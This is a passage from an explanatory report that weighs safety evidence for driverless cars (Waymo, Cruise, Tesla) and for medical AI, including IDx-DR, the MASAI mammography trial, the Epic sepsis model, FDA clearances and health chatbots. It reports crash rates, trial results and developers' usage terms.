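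Even after rough corrections for empty cars and unreported crashes, Waymo would have 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If every Waymo had carried a passenger, Jang's shares suggest about 56% more injury crashes, or 285 instead of 183. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes lowers the human figure from 1,024 to 696. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count still includes minor injuries that a human driver would never have reported. The average human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain after correcting for them.

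The comparison provides much less evidence about new conditions. It covers mapped city streets with little or no snow, and it does not adjust for time of day. It also pools years of software versions, so it cannot show how safe the current version is.

### Whether the miles suffice for a claim about deaths

Waymo's miles do not show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, as Waymo itself says. Its 271 million miles would just about meet the 3/n test for the 2025 national death rate if nobody had died. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and even one death raises the required distance to 431 million miles. A fair test would also need a human death rate for the same city streets instead of the national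 one.

Waymo offers indirect evidence from a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but a simulation of past crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

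### Cruise, and a fallback that did harm

Like Waymo, Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless cars in a restricted area. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems (2024)* found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise's crashes also tended to be more severe. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the crashes Cruise reported to be possibly serious enough to involve the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies.

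On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. The car then carried out its normal fallback of pulling over, and dragged her about 6 metres. The safest action was to stay still, although pulling over is a sensible way to reach a safe state after most collisions. The fallback relied on the same faulty perception as the driving software.

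Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The failures that came as Waymo grew

Waymo's problems have done much less harm, but several have come back after a fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes most of this sequence:

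| Date | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing | Recall of about 3,000 cars |
| January 2026 | A car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries | NTSB investigation |
| May 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
| April to June 2026 | Cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways | Freeway service paused; recall of nearly 3,900 cars |
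| November 2026 | Three cars entered a freeway construction closure; another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | California bars Waymo from freeways |

The Austin school district counted 19 times in 2025 that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, including five after Waymo updated the software to prevent this. Waymo also had repeated trouble on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 and resumed in July. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway service both there and in its other markets.

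These failures hardly affect the injury figures, because nobody was hurt in the construction closures and the injury comparison excludes freeways. Yet a car that drives into a work zone could kill several people, so the low injury rate on city streets did not justify keeping the freeway service running.

Human drivers make different mistakes, but cars with the same software may all make the same one when they meet the same cones, as the three cars that entered the closure show. A rare fault also shows up more often as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile was falling.

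Waymo's restricted approach helped California to respond. Because Waymo had added freeways as a separate step, the state could stop the service there and leave it running on city streets. Withdrawing FSD from one type of road would be harder, since millions of owners already choose where to use it.

### Driverless service in late 2026

Both companies now run driverless taxis in limited areas:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
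|---|---|---|
| Cities | 15 across the United States | Five in Texas and three in Florida |
| Cars registered for driverless use in Texas, 17 November | 1,321 | 1,507 |
| Roads | City streets; freeways suspended | Mostly slower streets; largely avoids highways |
| Published driverless miles | 271.3 million by June | 3.1 million by mid-October |

The registrations come from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Earlier this year, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

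Motional and Amazon's Zoox are also expanding, but IIHS noted in July that only Waymo had voluntarily provided its driverless mileage, so outsiders could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai have also chosen to run driverless cars in limited areas.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo expands its service, first with trials on closed courses and then with phased testing on public roads. The company uses its own safety case to decide when a release is ready. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its past results give some support for moving from city to city, since it had between 65% and 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in each of the five places with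 enough data. But those results did not reveal the trouble on freeways, so a new type of road seems to need more fresh evidence than a new city does.

**Tesla's evidence for removing the supervisor.** Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. But several of these crashes were bumps at 1 to 4 miles per hour that a person might never report, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Fortune adds that Tesla withholds its crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't read them as IIHS read those of other companies.

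Tesla's count of robotaxi miles without a monitor starts from 22 January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla cited that distance and safety record in July. By October the total was 3.1 million miles with no injuries, and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 injury crashes in 380,000 miles. The July figure was very weak evidence of safety, because an average driver would have had a one in three chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

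The October figure is much better. If human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, Tesla's record of none means, with 95% confidence, that its rate is at least two-thirds lower. The main doubt is whether the benchmark fits such easy driving. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that the median speed before Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes was 1 mph and that none happened on a highway. The total also leaves out all miles with a monitor aboard. NHTSA is examining reports that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools.

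Tesla has in effect adopted the restricted approach too. Its years of supervised driving across the country did not remove the need to start driverless operation in a small area. *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (UA.News, 2026) reports that owners' cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the robotaxi zones, and that California still requires a safety driver in Tesla's taxis.

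They may have shortened the time Tesla spends there. Tesla went from one city to eight in less than a year, while Waymo took about four years to reach its fourth. Tesla could also have moved faster because Waymo had already shown regulators and passengers that driverless cars could work, or because Tesla accepted weaker evidence at each step. More miles would help distinguish these explanations. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious injury to show that it does better than human drivers.

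## Medicine: from second reader to autonomous diagnosis, and the general-purpose chatbot

Carmakers reduced the risk by keeping a human supervisor or by restricting where the car drives. Medicine has used both methods. Most medical software advises a doctor, and the first system to diagnose without a specialist answered one question about one disease. General-purpose chatbots then began answering all kinds of health questions without either safeguard.

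### From marking images to diagnosis

In 1998 the FDA approved a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to look at again. In February 2018 it authorised software that searches brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a stroke specialist, so that urgent patients move up the queue. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. IDx-DR came only two months after the stroke software, so experience with sorting urgent cases can have done little to prepare for autonomous diagnosis, and IDx-DR needed its own evidence.

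Imaging Technology News (2023) mentions several studies in which older marking software could make radiologists perform worse, even though marking looks like the safest role because the radiologist examines the whole image anyway.

Software that sorts scans by urgency changes when a doctor reads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial of stroke alerts in four hospitals. Among 243 treated patients, the alerts led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was not designed to show whether patients recovered better. If the software misses a blockage, a doctor still reads the scan, but perhaps later than before, because flagged patients have moved ahead.

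### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and this damage is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. IDx-DR examines four photographs of the retinas. Separate detectors, mostly neural networks, look for particular signs such as small haemorrhages, and another learned component combines their outputs into a decision on whether to refer the patient. Another algorithm alerts the operator within seconds if a photograph is too poor to use.

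Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the trial behind the authorisation. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, and the developers froze the system beforehand. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and a depth scan of the retina, and a specialist centre graded the images. The results for the 819 people with complete data were these:

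| | IDx-DR detected disease | IDx-DR detected none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild disease or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The company had discussed its goals with the FDA in advance: 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true figure could be slightly below the goal.

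Missing data could have hidden a worse result, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still high enough to rule out the level that the trial had defined as inferior. Another 33 people had photographs that the system could not use, and ten of them had the disease, so a clinic has to refer such patients as well. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it included patients without a usable image.

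An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because of the stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and partly because less practised staff took the photographs. The trial was valuable because it tested the system where clinics would use it.

Several features of the disease made it a good candidate for autonomous diagnosis:

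- **An agreed right answer.** Specialists already had a standard scale for grading the disease, and a threshold on it for referral.
- **Mistakes that somebody can usually correct.** An eye specialist examines everyone whom the system refers, so a false alarm does not lead straight to treatment. The disease usually develops slowly, so a yearly test gives the clinic another chance to catch a missed case. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 people whose disease already threatened their sight.
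- **A poor alternative.** Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Among 1,000 people with the disease, over 500 might go unexamined, however good the specialists are. If all 1,000 had the IDx-DR test at an ordinary appointment, it would miss about 130.

Because its task is narrow, the system can also overlook other diseases. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 people may have had glaucoma, a different eye disease, and got no referral. A patient who takes a clear result to mean healthy eyes could be worse off than one who knows their eyes haven't been checked.

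*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the system as a tool for deciding who needs a specialist, not for making the final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability, which is unusual, and reports that over 1,000 clinics have installed the system. But *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of such systems measure accuracy, not whether patients keep their sight.

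### The MASAI mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an AI system that scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the others, so the system went beyond advising radiologists and determined which women got a second reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The final results appeared in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. They are often aggressive, so a rise in them would show that dropping the second reader had done harm. The table combines these results with the detection rates and workload that Sánchez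 gives from an earlier analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work for radiologists | 44% less | |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result narrowly ruled out a larger increase, but it did not prove that interval cancers had fallen.

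AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected until the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those women would not help them. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than most medical AI has, because it covers software and radiologists working together in ordinary use. The trial's leader reports in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

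The next step would be to let AI read some mammograms alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%), close enough to count as non-inferior. But MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so it did not test AI reading alone.

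### Doctors often follow wrong advice

A second reader adds safety only if the two readers make separate judgements. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

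| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm that wrong advice does, because they compare readings given wrong advice with readings given correct advice, rather than with unaided readings. The error rate was also far higher than in real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

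In a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, they caught 71% without it but only 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had not marked.

If an AI system misses 100 cancers, a reader who performs as well as without the AI would also miss 29 of them, but at the rate in this experiment the reader would miss 61. The safety calculation for a second reader therefore has to use the reader's performance *with* the AI, or it will make the combination look about twice as good as it is. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment was small and used an unusually large share of cases that the AI got wrong.

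Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial included no doctors without the course, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem is partly with advice in general.

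Doctors who use AI may also become less skilled at working without it. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction, and a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

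MASAI's good result is consistent with these experiments. Its radiologists may well have relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, but the trial's results include any errors this caused, and the gains were larger. AI advice can improve care on average while still causing some serious mistakes. A doctor's signature on the report does not make the advice low-stakes, and a hospital needs a trial of doctors and software together to find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

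### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and it caught a third of sepsis cases. In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would raise about 180 alerts, of which 23 would be correct, and miss the other 47 cases.

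Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. One reason for the gap was how Epic defined a sepsis case. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study criticises Epic for identifying sepsis from billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the judgement of the doctors it was meant to alert.

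No nurse or doctor could have discovered this at the bedside, because each saw only one alert at a time. A hospital could have found it by running a silent trial before turning the alerts on.

Epic released a new version in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, and that it adopted the international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust the new model to their own past patients.

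Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version in all four systems. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis.

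Even the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis before the new model's scores started to count, because scores in the first hour do not count unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were included, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there. An alert might have added little for these patients, since many were probably visibly ill on arrival.

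The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model locally. The study measured how well the model predicts cases, so it does not show whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

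### Clearance without trials, and recalls

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to run a trial on patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three had been through a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

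These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through the FDA's summary of each device, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. Many devices without a registered trial have other clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the records for 180 did not include this information. Such a study may show that software finds fractures accurately without showing that patients heal any better.

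Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as the type of manufacturer and the medical specialty.

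This does not prove that more trials would have prevented the recalls. Ren and colleagues found that software built into a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls may have nothing to do with the learned component. Once they accounted for such differences, the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence became weak and uncertain. Recalls also happen only when somebody notices a fault, and the first Epic model missed two-thirds of cases while working as designed.

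### Chatbots and the public

General-purpose language models reached patients without going through any of these steps. A chatbot has no fixed list of diseases and no set threshold for referral. As with IDx-DR, no clinician checks the answer when somebody at home asks about a headache, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. One in six American adults was already consulting chatbots about health at least monthly when *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested how well this works.

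Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The experimenters then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

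Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a condition, where the control group had 1.76 times the odds of success.

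Information got lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because people often left out symptoms and the models sometimes misread what they wrote. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

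Neither of the usual tests done without real users predicted this. The models mostly scored higher on medical exam questions than with real users, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. Tests with language models simulating patients also overestimated how well the models did with real users. The researchers concluded that such models were not ready for direct patient care (Nature Asia, 2026).

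The study used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and today's are far stronger. A better model might ask about the missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, which would address both of the main problems. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain may describe their symptoms more fully. We therefore can't infer from the study how people fare with a chatbot in late 2026, but it does show that developers can't determine this from exam scores.

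Answer quality also varied among older models. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 888 answers that four chatbots gave to the kinds of questions patients ask. They rated between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

Doctors have had some of the same trouble as the public. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later designs may do better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It concludes that the benefit may depend on how suggestions fit into the doctor's reasoning as well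 as on the model's ability, and reports a sign of over-reliance.

### What AI developers' terms allow

The main developers restrict high-risk uses in their terms. These are the versions in force at the end of 2025, and anyone building a product should check for later changes:

| Developer | What the terms forbid | When a qualified person or other human must take part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automating high-stakes decisions without human review, including in medicine, critical infrastructure and safety components | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved in tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice |
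| Anthropic | No general ban on health uses | A qualified professional must review health advice before a business gives it to consumers; general wellness advice is exempt |
| Google | Use of its Gemini developer service in clinical practice or to give medical advice | A human must supervise automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights, including in healthcare |
| Meta (Llama models) | Unlicensed medical practice; operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery | Anyone practising medicine with the model needs the usual licence |

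Google's developer terms are the strictest about medicine, while Anthropic's allow a business to offer health advice if it pays for professional review. OpenAI's and Meta's terms cover both medicine and some of the industrial uses that CISA warns about.

All of these rules are hard to enforce. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for suspicious use and close accounts. It can see that a customer's product gives advice about chest pain, but it would need audits or records from the customer to check whether a doctor reads the advice before the patient does. The developer of a model that anyone can download, such as Llama, usually cannot see how it is used, and if it hears of a violation, it can only take legal action.

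The terms also do little in the most common case, where a person asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, because no business is involved that could arrange a professional review. In practice, the person's protection depends on how the model answers, so testing with real users matters more than the wording of the terms.

### People who have no other care

The best argument for allowing such use is that many people cannot easily see a doctor, because they cannot afford one, live too far away or would wait weeks for an appointment. For them, a chatbot that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time could still be much better than guessing. A ban would also be unlikely to stop them from asking, and might push them towards worse sources.

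This argument rightly compares the chatbot with what people would otherwise do. Bean and colleagues made the same comparison and found that the chatbots of 2024 did no better. However, their participants had web search and lived in a country with a public health service. The result might differ for someone with neither, which they did not test.

People without medical care also have the least protection from a chatbot's mistakes. A specialist corrects IDx-DR's false alarms, but probably nobody will correct a chatbot that wrongly tells someone with no doctor that a headache is harmless. Advice to see a doctor, the safe answer for many symptoms, is of little use to people who cannot see one.

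IDx-DR's developers also argued that many patients were going without care, and they ran a trial in the clinics where those patients would use the system. Chatbot developers could run a similar trial quickly. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points in how often people chose the right response. A developer could repeat a trial of that size for each major model and include people who have no regular doctor.
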